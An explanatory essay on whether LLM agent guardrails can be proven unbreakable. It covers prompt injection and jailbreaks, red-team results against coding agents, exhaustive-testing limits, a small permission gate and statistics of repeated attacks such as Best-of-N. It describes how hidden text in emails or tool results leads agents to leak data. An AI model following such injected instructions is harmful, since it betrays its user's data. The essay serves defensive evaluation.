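# Can the guardrails of deployed LLM agents be made unbreakable, and what would count as evidence?

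## What would it mean for an agent's guardrails to be unbreakable?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools. Ordinary software extracts commands from the model's output and executes them, for example by sending mail, running code or paying a bill. A guardrail is any mechanism meant to stop the agent from producing forbidden output or taking forbidden actions.

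One example of an agent is an email assistant that can read its user's messages, open files and send mail. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the messages into one long text. The model continues that text with either an answer or a command, such as opening an attachment. If it writes a command, the software runs it, adds the result to the text and passes everything back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

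A developer can put a guardrail on this assistant in three places. The first is the model's training, which can teach it to refuse certain requests and to rank its user's instructions above anything in an email that looks like an instruction. The second is a filter, a separate program that checks the model's input or output and blocks what looks dangerous. The third is the software that carries out the model's commands, which might have a rule that mail goes only to people in the user's address book. Training and filters both rely on learned judgement, which can be wrong. The address-book rule only checks the recipient against a list, so clever wording has no effect on it, but it also stops the user from writing to a new client.

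Commercial agents often combine all three. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding agent in which fixed permission rules apply first, a classifier then checks each action the model proposes, and a detector scans outside material for hidden instructions. With layers like these, it matters which one a claim is about. If hidden text in an email leads the model to write a command forwarding the user's tax return, and the address-book rule blocks it, the guardrail in the model has failed but the assistant as a whole has not forwarded the tax return.

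### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and threat models

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a system to do what its guardrails forbid, such as a prompt that coaxes the email assistant into drafting a fraudulent invoice. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Someone else hides instructions in material the agent reads, and these make the agent act against the user's intent. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, has long complained that people confuse the two, and he tried again to separate them in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024). By his test, quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text.

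Prompt injection is possible because LLMs don't keep commands and data apart, as David C explained for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A database can separate the two, so that it never executes a customer's name as a command. An LLM predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as the equivalent flaw in databases, and he warns buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" it.

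Email assistants already face this danger. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda found phishing messages designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. An email assistant also has the three features that, according to Willison, leave an agent open to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

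Whether a guardrail holds depends on the attacks it faces. A threat model describes those attacks by specifying who the attacker is, what access, knowledge and budget they have, and what counts as success. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning in a similar way, by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. For the email assistant, one threat model might be a stranger who can send it fifty messages, never sees what it does with them, doesn't know which filter it uses, and succeeds if any file reaches an outside address. Giving that stranger a private copy of the assistant to practise on would change the threat model, and quite possibly whether the guardrail holds.

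### Four claims that get run together

People who call a guardrail robust, secure or unbreakable may mean any of these:

1. Nobody has found an attack that works.
2. Attacks succeed at a rate below p.
3. Finding an attack that works costs more than C.
4. No attack in the class K works.

The claim that nobody has found an attack describes only the past. Its value as evidence depends on how hard people have searched, because it can be true of a system that experts have attacked for a year or of one that nobody has tried to attack.

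An attack success rate depends on which attacks are tried and how successes are counted. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes across 129 browser scenarios and, for the same Anthropic model, a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. These figures don't conflict, because the two tests use different attacks and count successes differently. A low rate is also compatible with an attack that works every time, provided that attack is rare among those tried. An attacker who finds it will reuse it rather than keep picking attacks at random.

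A cost claim says that a working attack exists but takes a certain amount of resources to find. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist, has published a proof that any finite set of guardrails can be defeated by some prompt. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* quotes him as aiming for a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". The idea is an old one in computer security. At COMPASS '96, a conference on computer assurance, a speaker from Chalmers University in Sweden described having students try to breach a system to measure the effort required. According to the *Conference Report*, the breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution with an expected time of four hours. Under that distribution, even after ten hours without a breach, the expected wait for the next one is still four hours. If attacks on agents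 follow a similar pattern, a period without breaches is not evidence that a system has become harder to break. A cost claim also needs a date, because one newly published method can suddenly reduce the resources an attacker needs.

Of the four claims, only the one about a class of attacks deserves the word "unbreakable", and only for that class. The class K might be "all text that a stranger can put in an email", with success defined as mail leaving for an address outside the address book. The claim is then that no attack in K succeeds. One success would refute it, while a thousand failures would establish it only for the thousand attacks tried, which are a tiny fraction of K if K includes every possible email. Because an LLM's output can vary from run to run, the claim must also specify whether "succeeds" means on any run or on some share of runs.

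One successful attack has a much smaller effect on the other claims. It disproves the statement that nobody has found an attack, but the record of earlier failures stays the same. It barely changes a rate measured over hundreds of attempts, and it refutes a cost claim only if the attacker spent less than C.

A claim about one set of attacks can quickly turn into a claim about attacks in general, as happened when auto mode became the default setting in Claude Code in August 2026. Anthropic had commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so the zero rate applied only to that collection. In the article reporting this result, Anthropic also gave a 7% miss rate for the classifier on a different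 set of attacks, which the safety company Apollo Research had built to find its weak points, and conceded that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". Willison (2026) recorded a less careful remark by Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic, who said the company should have titled the article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wanted more independent confirmation first.

Contrary evidence came within three weeks, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack on Opus 5 in auto mode on 26 August. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that the main version succeeded in three of five runs, and that two configurations of a variant succeeded in three of five and four of five. Rehberger warned that these samples were too small to give a general success rate. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, added that in a few cases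 the guardrail had blocked the agent's own attempt to stop the harmful code. These results don't invalidate the 720 failures. But "defeating" the problem, taken literally, means that no attack of the kind works, and a few successful runs are enough to disprove that.

### Herley's argument

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, built a general argument on this asymmetry in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). Security is about the future, so his argument treats a system as secure if no bad outcome will ever befall it. Observing a bad outcome shows that the system was not secure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because a bad outcome could still happen later.

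To refute the statement "you must do X to be secure", a critic has to produce a secure system that doesn't do X, which is impossible because nobody can identify a secure system by observation. Evidence therefore can't refute a claim that a measure is necessary, although one successful attack on a system that has the measure refutes a claim that it is sufficient. Herley worried that defences only accumulate, because new attacks can justify adding a measure but nothing can justify removing one. He mentions that he had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but by his own reasoning this doesn't refute someone who calls the password insecure.

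A successful attack would falsify the claim "this agent is unbreakable", but no observation could verify it. The sceptic's claim that "somebody will break this agent eventually" is unfalsifiable because it gives no date, so no number of years without a break would contradict it. To make more than an untestable claim, a sceptic has to name a date or a price for the break, or else offer a proof.

Naming an attacker, a budget and a deadline makes a claim about guardrails testable, but passing the test doesn't show that the guardrails are unbreakable. Suppose a developer predicts that fifty named testers, with a hundred hours each and full knowledge of the filters, will fail to get a file out of the email assistant before the end of March. On 1 April everybody knows whether the prediction came true, and later events can't overturn it, but the result covers only those fifty people. A customer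 wants to know that no attacker of similar means could succeed, which the testers' failure doesn't establish. Herley argues that it doesn't help to claim that an attack cannot happen instead of that it will not, because nobody can observe an impossibility either. Stating the terms is still useful because it settles in advance what would count as a refutation, which a phrase like "a sufficiently motivated attacker" (Herley's example) never does.

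A claim that a guardrail improves safety also needs a test it could fail. Herley compares passengers on ships with and without lifeboats, who fare equally well until a ship sinks. The 720 attempts on auto mode are weak evidence for the guardrail for the same reason. Anthropic reports that the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, about once in 1,100 attempts, against its latest models with no additional safeguards, so the classifier had almost nothing left to catch. Anthropic's other experiment is better evidence of improvement. Its research vendor slipped one clearly dangerous command into the approval prompts of 1,053 paid testers, who stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. If the two rates had been equal, the claim that auto mode beats human review in that situation would have failed.

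Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) think this framing is out of date. In *Practicing a Science of Security*, a response to a later paper by Herley and Paul van Oorschot, they object that philosophers of science have largely left falsification behind as a standard. They argue that working scientists seldom deal in statements that a single observation can refute, and that it is more useful to ask when the evidence warrants a generalisation. This seems right as a description of science. The asymmetry remains, because a single counterexample does refute "no attack in K works". But their objection exposes a gap in Herley's argument, which treats an agent that has withstood 720 attempts the same as one that nobody has tried to attack, since nobody has observed either to be secure. Any sensible buyer would prefer the first, and how strongly to prefer it is a question about evidence that the asymmetry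 cannot settle. Herley also wants claims to be corroborated as well as open to contradiction, so the two positions are closer than they seem.

A proof of security can go beyond what observation shows, but it depends on assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. Herley notes that a successful attack will reveal when a defender has wrongly assumed that attackers cannot do something, but nothing will ever reveal the opposite mistake, which merely makes the defence wasteful. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, conclude that nobody can rigorously prove a real-world system invulnerable to all attacks, because whether the system meets the proof's assumptions is an empirical question. They write that a formal guarantee is valuable because it "concentrates doubt on the assumptions".

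Experience with older software shows both the limits and the value of a proof. DFC, a candidate in NIST's competition for a new encryption standard in the late 1990s, came with a proof of security against some forms of attack. The *Status Report on the First Round* records that other cryptographers attacked weakened versions of the cipher with methods outside the proof's model. CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code for a machine to run) with a proof of correctness, did much better. *The HACMS program* reports that the computer scientist John Regehr tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs. The bugs in CompCert were in a part that the proof didn't cover and in its model of the hardware. Regehr's team spent about six years of processor time searching CompCert for a kind of bug that every other compiler they tested had, and found none.

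Similarly, a guarantee for the email assistant might be a proof that no incoming text can make it send mail outside the address book. It would still be uncertain whether the software enforces that rule and whether an attacker can get into the address book.

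## Could an agent simply be tested on every possible input?

The most direct way to prove that no attack in some class works is to try every attack in it. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered testing every input to a much simpler device, a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and at tens of microseconds each they would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that tests can reveal bugs in a program but can never prove that it has none.

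His example is dated, because a machine that did a billion multiplications a second would finish the job in about seven months. But faster machines make almost no difference to whether a language model can be tested on every possible input.

### Counting the inputs

LLMs read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^10 possible strings of two tokens and 10^100 of twenty, which is about the length of a sentence. A vocabulary of 100,000 is a cautious assumption. The Hugging Face forum thread *Doesn't gpt-oss use tiktoken?* gives the vocabulary of OpenAI's gpt-oss models as 201,088 tokens, which makes the number of twenty-token strings about a million times larger.

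The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so a machine running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have done about 4 × 10^26 tests. That covers every five-token string, but fewer than one in two thousand six-token strings.

| Length of input | Number of strings | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 10^15 | 12 days |
| 5 tokens | 10^25 | 300 million years |
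| 6 tokens | 10^30 | 30 trillion years |
| 20 tokens | 10^100 | 3 × 10^83 years |

A machine a billion times faster would only get as far as the seven-token strings. Real tests are also far slower and more expensive than these imaginary ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens. At that price, and with the same vocabulary, feeding the model every two-token string would cost $160,000, and every three-token string would cost $24 billion.

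Twenty tokens is also a tiny input. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a context window of a million tokens for that model, which is the most text it can take in at once. The number of strings that fill it is a 1 followed by five million zeros. Vassilev (2025) remarks in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that there aren't enough resources on Earth to go through them all.

Most of these strings are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to test. Even if only ten of the 100,000 tokens could sensibly come next at any point, there would be 10^100 sensible strings of a hundred tokens, the length of a short paragraph. An attacker could also use gibberish, which these tests would not cover.

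### What an agent adds

The email assistant's software calls the model many times during a task, and each call depends on the earlier ones, so exhaustive testing has to cover sequences of calls as well as the single inputs counted so far. If the assistant makes ten tool calls, and each can return any of a hundred results, a single request can lead to 10^20 different histories. At a billion histories a second, testing them all would take about 3,000 years.

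Testers can't easily list those results beforehand, because the agent chooses its sources as it runs. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, after reviewing 240 documented testing practices. They add that an agent with a lasting memory changes during use even if nobody modifies its software. A complete test in March would therefore apply only to the assistant with the memory it had then.

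Whether a command is safe also depends on the world outside the agent. A command to send a file to "Maria in accounts" is harmless on Monday but leaks the file on Tuesday if somebody has changed Maria's address book entry in between.

An agent can also respond differently to the same input, because an LLM assigns a probability to each possible next token and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the likeliest tokens. For Claude Fable 5.1, AWS accepts only the value 1.0, so a developer can't use this setting to turn off the randomness. Richard and colleagues cite evidence that LLM outputs vary even under settings that users expect to be deterministic. Testing each input once is therefore not enough, and the number of runs needed is a statistical question.

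Larger agent systems have even more possible inputs. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. Each subagent handles part of the task, and what it writes can become input for another.

### How software testers get by with fewer tests

Ordinary programs also have too many inputs to try, and testers have developed ways of choosing a few. One is to divide the inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should handle in the same way. Suppose a ticket machine charges full fare from age 18 to 64. A tester can try one age below that range, one inside it and one above it, plus 17, 18, 64 and 65, because programmers often make mistakes at the edges. Seven tests can stand in for every age because the program only compares the age with two numbers, which the tester can confirm by reading the code. Dijkstra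 wrote in *On the reliability of programs* that, by studying a mechanism's internal structure, people convince themselves that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well".

Nobody can do this for an LLM, because nobody knows which prompts it treats alike, and similar wording is a poor guide. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Antidote or Placebo?* with a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Misspelling one letter in a question left the verdict unchanged, but misspelling a different letter reversed it.

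Grouping an agent's actions has the same problem. Richard and colleagues imagine a military planning agent that proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit. The other screens the main attack, which would lose that protection an hour before it begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both proposals in the class "reassign a unit" and might test only the first.

Testers also measure coverage, which is how much of a program their tests have exercised. Statement coverage is the share of instructions that the tests have run. Branch coverage is the share of the program's choices, such as "send if the recipient is in the address book, otherwise refuse", that the tests have taken each way. Low coverage is a clear warning, since tests cannot reveal errors in code they never run. High coverage is weaker evidence, even for ordinary programs, because an instruction can work for one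 value and fail for another.

Code coverage is almost meaningless as a measure of how thoroughly the LLM itself has been tested. The software that runs the model does much the same arithmetic whatever the prompt, so one harmless prompt covers nearly all of the code. What the model has learned is stored in the billions of numbers used in that arithmetic.

Coverage still makes sense for the ordinary software around the model, although developers often neglect it. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) found that, of 98 conditions that control how agents' work is organised, existing tests fully covered only 14 and left 62 uncovered. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to replace the model with a stand-in that gives prepared answers, so that every test is repeatable. Such tests show how the software handles answers the tester thought of, but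 not which answers the real model will give.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that there is no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes alternatives, including measuring coverage over a list of ways agents fail. That would be useful, but such a list can't include failures nobody has thought of.

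Other researchers have tried to measure coverage inside the model. A neural network is made of units called neurons, each of which outputs a number. In its simplest form, neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output passes some threshold at least once during testing. Ren and colleagues gave BERT, an older language model, 5,000 ordinary texts that it classified correctly. At the lowest threshold, these texts activated all of its neurons. Attack programs then slightly changed the texts to produce another 5,000 that BERT got wrong. The original texts had revealed none of these errors, despite their full coverage.

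Ren and colleagues also compared the misclassified texts with similarly altered texts that were still classified correctly. Adding the misclassified texts raised coverage only about 0.3% more than adding the others. Coverage rose mainly because the texts were new, whether or not they revealed an error.

The models in this experiment (BERT, T5 and Llama-2) are old and small by today's standards, but the underlying problem doesn't depend on size. Neuron coverage in this simple form checks each neuron separately, while a model's behaviour depends on combinations of neurons. Similarly, testing ten light switches all on and then all off puts every switch in both positions, but covers only two of the 1,024 possible combinations.

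Some evidence supports these measures. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found that neuron coverage differs significantly between ordinary queries and jailbreaks, which could help a filter recognise jailbreaks. Ren and colleagues found that coverage usually reflects how varied a set of tests is, so it can reveal a narrow set. *RACC* (2026) argues that the older measures need too much computation for large models and instead tracks patterns of internal activity associated with safety concepts. These measures may lead to better tests, but they don't show that no working jailbreak remains.

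Fuzzing means running software on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. John Regehr's random tests of compilers were closely related. Fuzzing suits ordinary software because each run takes little time and computation, and a crash is easy to recognise. Many fuzzers also use code coverage as a guide and keep altering any input that reached new code.

An agent's run can take from seconds to days. An agent that forwards the wrong file also doesn't crash, so a person or another program has to judge what happened. The fuzzer also lacks a good measure of coverage to guide its search. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* still lists how to adapt fuzzing to agents as an open question. To account for randomness, it suggests pass thresholds such as success on at least 95% of runs. That might be enough for an agent that books restaurants, but it is a poor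 standard for a guardrail because an attacker who fails can try again.

Automated searches do find weaknesses. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) used a program to generate 1,000 test cases for each of two settings in which agents use tools. It then measured how much unsafe behaviour escaped a set of rules derived from existing benchmarks, using the first 10 cases, the first 20 and so on up to the first 100. Larger batches exposed a wider range of unsafe behaviour, but the gains shrank with each increase. This could mean either that the agent has few weaknesses left or that the generator has stopped producing new kinds of test cases.

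### A gate with 24 cases

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception to Dijkstra's remark. If a function has finitely many inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. But the number must also be small enough to test. On a programmers' mailing list, Watanabe (2015) quotes Paul Bristow's estimate that a tester could try every 32-bit number, but would need about 50 years to try every 64-bit number.

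The result also holds only for the cases tested. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small artificial language. Every program that ever performed the forbidden operation did so by its sixth step, so a test that watched each program for eight steps classified them all correctly. Among random programs of 24 instructions, the same test passed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Watching for longer helps, but Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about behaviour up to a time limit must run for about that long on some programs.

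A developer can build an agent so that an important decision falls to a part small enough to test completely. Suppose that the email assistant has six tools, and that its software keeps a label for the most sensitive data the assistant has read during the task. Before any tool runs, a gate looks up the tool and the label in a table:

| Tool | Public | Internal | Confidential | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
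| Search mail | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Open a file | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Save a draft | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Add a calendar entry | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Send mail inside the company | allow | allow | block | block |
| Send mail outside the company | allow | block | block | block |

Six tools and four labels make 24 cases, and a test program can check them all in a fraction of a second. A table that allows or blocks each case can be filled in 2^24 ways (nearly 17 million), and passing all 24 checks rules out every one except the intended table. After only 23 checks, two possibilities would remain, and they might differ on whether confidential data can leave the company.

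The 24 checks are a proof only if the gate's decision depends on nothing except the tool and the label. For example, a gate that made an exception on Fridays would pass all 24 checks on a Thursday. Someone has to read the code to rule out such exceptions, which is easy for a table lookup. If the gate also classified each message as suspicious or not, there would again be more than 10^100 cases to check.

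Because the gate has no memory, the results of the 24 checks hold at every step of a task, however long it runs and whatever the model has read. An attacker can change which tool the model requests, but can't produce a case outside the 24 already checked.

The checks prove much less about the assistant as a whole. In security engineering, a reference monitor is a component that enforces rules on all access to data. NIST requires it to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely, according to CSF Tools' *AC-25*. The 24 checks help only with complete testing. If the assistant can also run code that connects directly to a mail server, it can send mail without going through the gate. If it can edit the file that holds the table, the table may have changed since it was checked.

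The labels can be wrong as well. If a classifier marks a tax return as public, the gate will let it out, as the table prescribes. A label can also get lost between tasks. The assistant might read a confidential contract and save a summary as a draft. When it opens the draft the next day, the software labels it internal. The assistant can then mail the summary to the whole company, even though the gate has followed the table at every step.

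Finally, the table itself may permit harm. It allows calendar entries under every label, which is a leak if other people can see the calendar. It also has no row for the assistant's answers to its user, so hidden text in an email could still lead the assistant to report that a fraudulent invoice is genuine, and the user might then pay it by hand.

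## What do thousands of failed attacks prove?

A tester can check all 24 cases of the gate but can only sample the inputs of the model that sends it commands. If the sample is random, the tester can use statistics to draw conclusions about inputs that nobody tried.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on a share p of all inputs, and a tester draws n of them independently at random. Each input passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester sees no failures and wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would have given such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

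(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent trials show no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

If none of 10,000 attacks succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is 0.03%. One success among them would raise the bound to about 0.05%. Lowering it to one in a billion would take three billion attacks without a success.

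Trials are easy to overcount. The 720 failed attempts on Claude Code's auto mode would give a bound of 0.4% if they were independent, but they were ten runs each of 72 scenarios. If the ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the test would amount to only 72 trials and the bound would be about 4%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, warns that a success rate over N attempts is meaningful only if randomness in the attack, the model or the defence makes the attempts genuinely different. It recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct responses by N. A ratio far below 1 reveals repetition, but a ratio near 1 is weaker evidence of independence, because a model can word the same refusal in ten ways.

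### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

The best-known reliability target for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

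In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a similar target, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that meets this target runs for about 10^10 hours between failures. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years. Even then, one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

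They also considered a shortcut called a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix its bugs. In one program from an earlier experiment, the rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

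Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a clean test. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derived this probability that a system will survive another t hours after t₀ hours without failure:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one tenth. An even chance of a billion more requires a billion hours without a failure first. A tester can claim more only by starting with strong grounds for confidence. For example, someone who wants a median of a million hours to the next failure, but will test for only a thousand, must already believe in the million-hour median before testing starts.

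When the breach rate is unknown, each hour without a breach is some evidence that it is low. In the experiment with students at Chalmers, the rate was already known, so the expected wait for a breach stayed at four hours however long the system had held out.

The hours without a failure are also evidence only about the version of the system that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that developers can become confident it hasn't only by running the software for a long time again. A developer who retrains an agent's model faces the same problem, since old test results don't automatically apply to the new model.

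Twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but it was now doubtful whether the test equipment, and the method for deciding which outcomes count as failures, could be trusted. They also said that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect, and rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit.

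Their worry about judging outcomes is serious for language models. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) used two automated judges to grade the same answers from small open models under attack. One judge flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the other 0.3%. In a blind audit of 500 answers from one of the models, human reviewers found that only 14% of the answers flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the second. They also rated as harmful about 3% of the answers that both judges had passed. At that rate, 10,000 "clean" answers would include about 300 harmful ones, while the rule of three would still give an upper bound of 0.03%.

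Testing works well for modest claims about ordinary use. To show that the email assistant picks the wrong recipient in fewer than one in 1,000 everyday requests, a developer needs about 3,000 error-free trials on a representative sample of requests, and a reliable way to spot mistakes.

### Attackers don't draw at random

All these calculations assume that the inputs in use resemble the inputs in the test. That is plausible for an aircraft, since bugs in the flight software don't affect the weather. But attackers look for an agent's weaknesses, so the inputs it receives depend on where it is weak.

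Suppose a tester draws emails at random, and one in a million makes the assistant forward a file every time it is sent. A test on 10,000 emails has a 99% chance of finding none of these. The tester then reports a failure rate below 0.03%, which is correct, since the true rate is 0.0001%. But an attacker who finds one of these emails can send it and succeed every time.

The bound also applies, in weaker form, to attackers who choose inputs somewhat differently from the tester. If an attacker is never more than c times as likely as the tester to send any particular input, the attacker's success rate is at most c times the tester's. With a bound of 0.03% and c = 100, the attacker succeeds at most 3% of the time. At c = 3,300, the bound reaches about 100% and is useless. An attacker can easily exceed that ratio by repeatedly sending one email that the tester had almost no chance of drawing.

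Even for a single model, the measured attack success rate depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports prompt-injection results for Claude Mythos 5, a model released in June to vetted partners. On a Gray Swan benchmark drawn from attacks that had worked on several models, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time. When professional red-teamers attacked the model in a web browser, without extra safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded. The tasks differed as well as the attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attackers' skill.

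### How small rates compound

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At a success rate of 0.41% per attempt, an attacker has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. The same formula applies to the rule of three, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.03% after 10,000 trials without a failure. A system whose true failure rate is at that bound has a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next 10,000 trials.

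The 0.41% is a measurement from the system card. Anthropic gives two rates for most of its tests. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The table below gives both rates for Mythos 5, along with the scenario-level rate the compounding formula predicts from the attempt-level rate. "Computer use" means operating a graphical interface directly.

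| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Predicted by compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 (20%) | 59% |
| Coding, with safeguards | 200 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 (28%) | 56% |
| Computer use, no safeguards | 200 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 (29%) | 81% |
| Computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 (21%) | 60% |
| Browser, no safeguards | 10 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 (55%) | 97% |
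| Browser, with safeguards | 10 | 6.5% | 25 of 129 (19%) | 49% |
| Browser, updated safeguards | 10 | 0% | 0 of 129 | 0% |

Wherever any attack succeeded, the formula predicted far too many broken scenarios, because it assumes that all scenarios are equally hard. Suppose instead that 11 of the 40 coding scenarios have a success rate of 1.5% per attempt and the other 29 can't be broken at all. The average is still 0.41%, but 200 attempts at each scenario would break only about 26% of them, close to what Anthropic observed. For any given average, uneven rates reduce the share of scenarios that get broken. But an attacker who can choose the scenario and picks one of the 11 weak ones would succeed within 200 attempts 95% of the time.

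In the two coding rows, adding the safeguards slightly lowered the share of successful attempts but raised the number of broken scenarios from 8 to 11. Anthropic explains that some scenarios went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, and that the difference isn't statistically significant. This is consistent with the rule of three, since a scenario with no successes in 200 attempts could easily have a success rate of 0.5%.

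Gray Swan's benchmark measures the probability of finding a successful attack within a given number of attempts, which is closer to what an attacker cares about. For Mythos 5, it was 0.1% for one attempt and 4.8% for a hundred. A developer who quoted only the first figure would understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

In the last row of the table, zero broken scenarios out of 129 gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the break rate for scenarios drawn in the same way. Even that bound is optimistic, because Anthropic developed the updated safeguards in response to the model's poor results in this evaluation, so the 129 scenarios were no longer a fresh sample.

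### Forecasting success over many attempts

Since plain compounding is unreliable, researchers have looked for curves that predict the results of a large attack from a small one. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, studied an attack that sends randomly altered copies of a forbidden request until one gets a harmful answer. They tried it on 159 requests with models that are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form, and 78% within 10,000 altered attempts. The share S of requests broken within N attempts roughly followed a power law:

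−log S = a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to the data. If b is 0.3, for example, making ten times as many attempts halves −log S, which is the same as taking the square root of S. A success rate of 25% would rise to 50%, and then to 71% after another tenfold increase in attempts.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the attack success rate at 10,000, or at 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts missed by 4.6 percentage points on average and were consistently too low for models where the final attack success rate was high. The method assumes that the trend in the first 1,000 attempts continues unchanged.

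Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a power law from how requests differ. They assume that each request has its own fixed success probability per attempt, θ, and therefore survives N independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. They also assume that θ varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. Averaging over all requests gives the share still unbroken after many attempts:

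1 − S(N) ≈ Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) × N^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The smaller α is, the more requests have a success probability near zero, and the more slowly the unbroken ones disappear. In practice, Feng and colleagues usually avoid the gamma functions by starting from the measured result after a small number of attempts n:

1 − S(N) ≈ (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

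If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% will be unbroken after 1,000.

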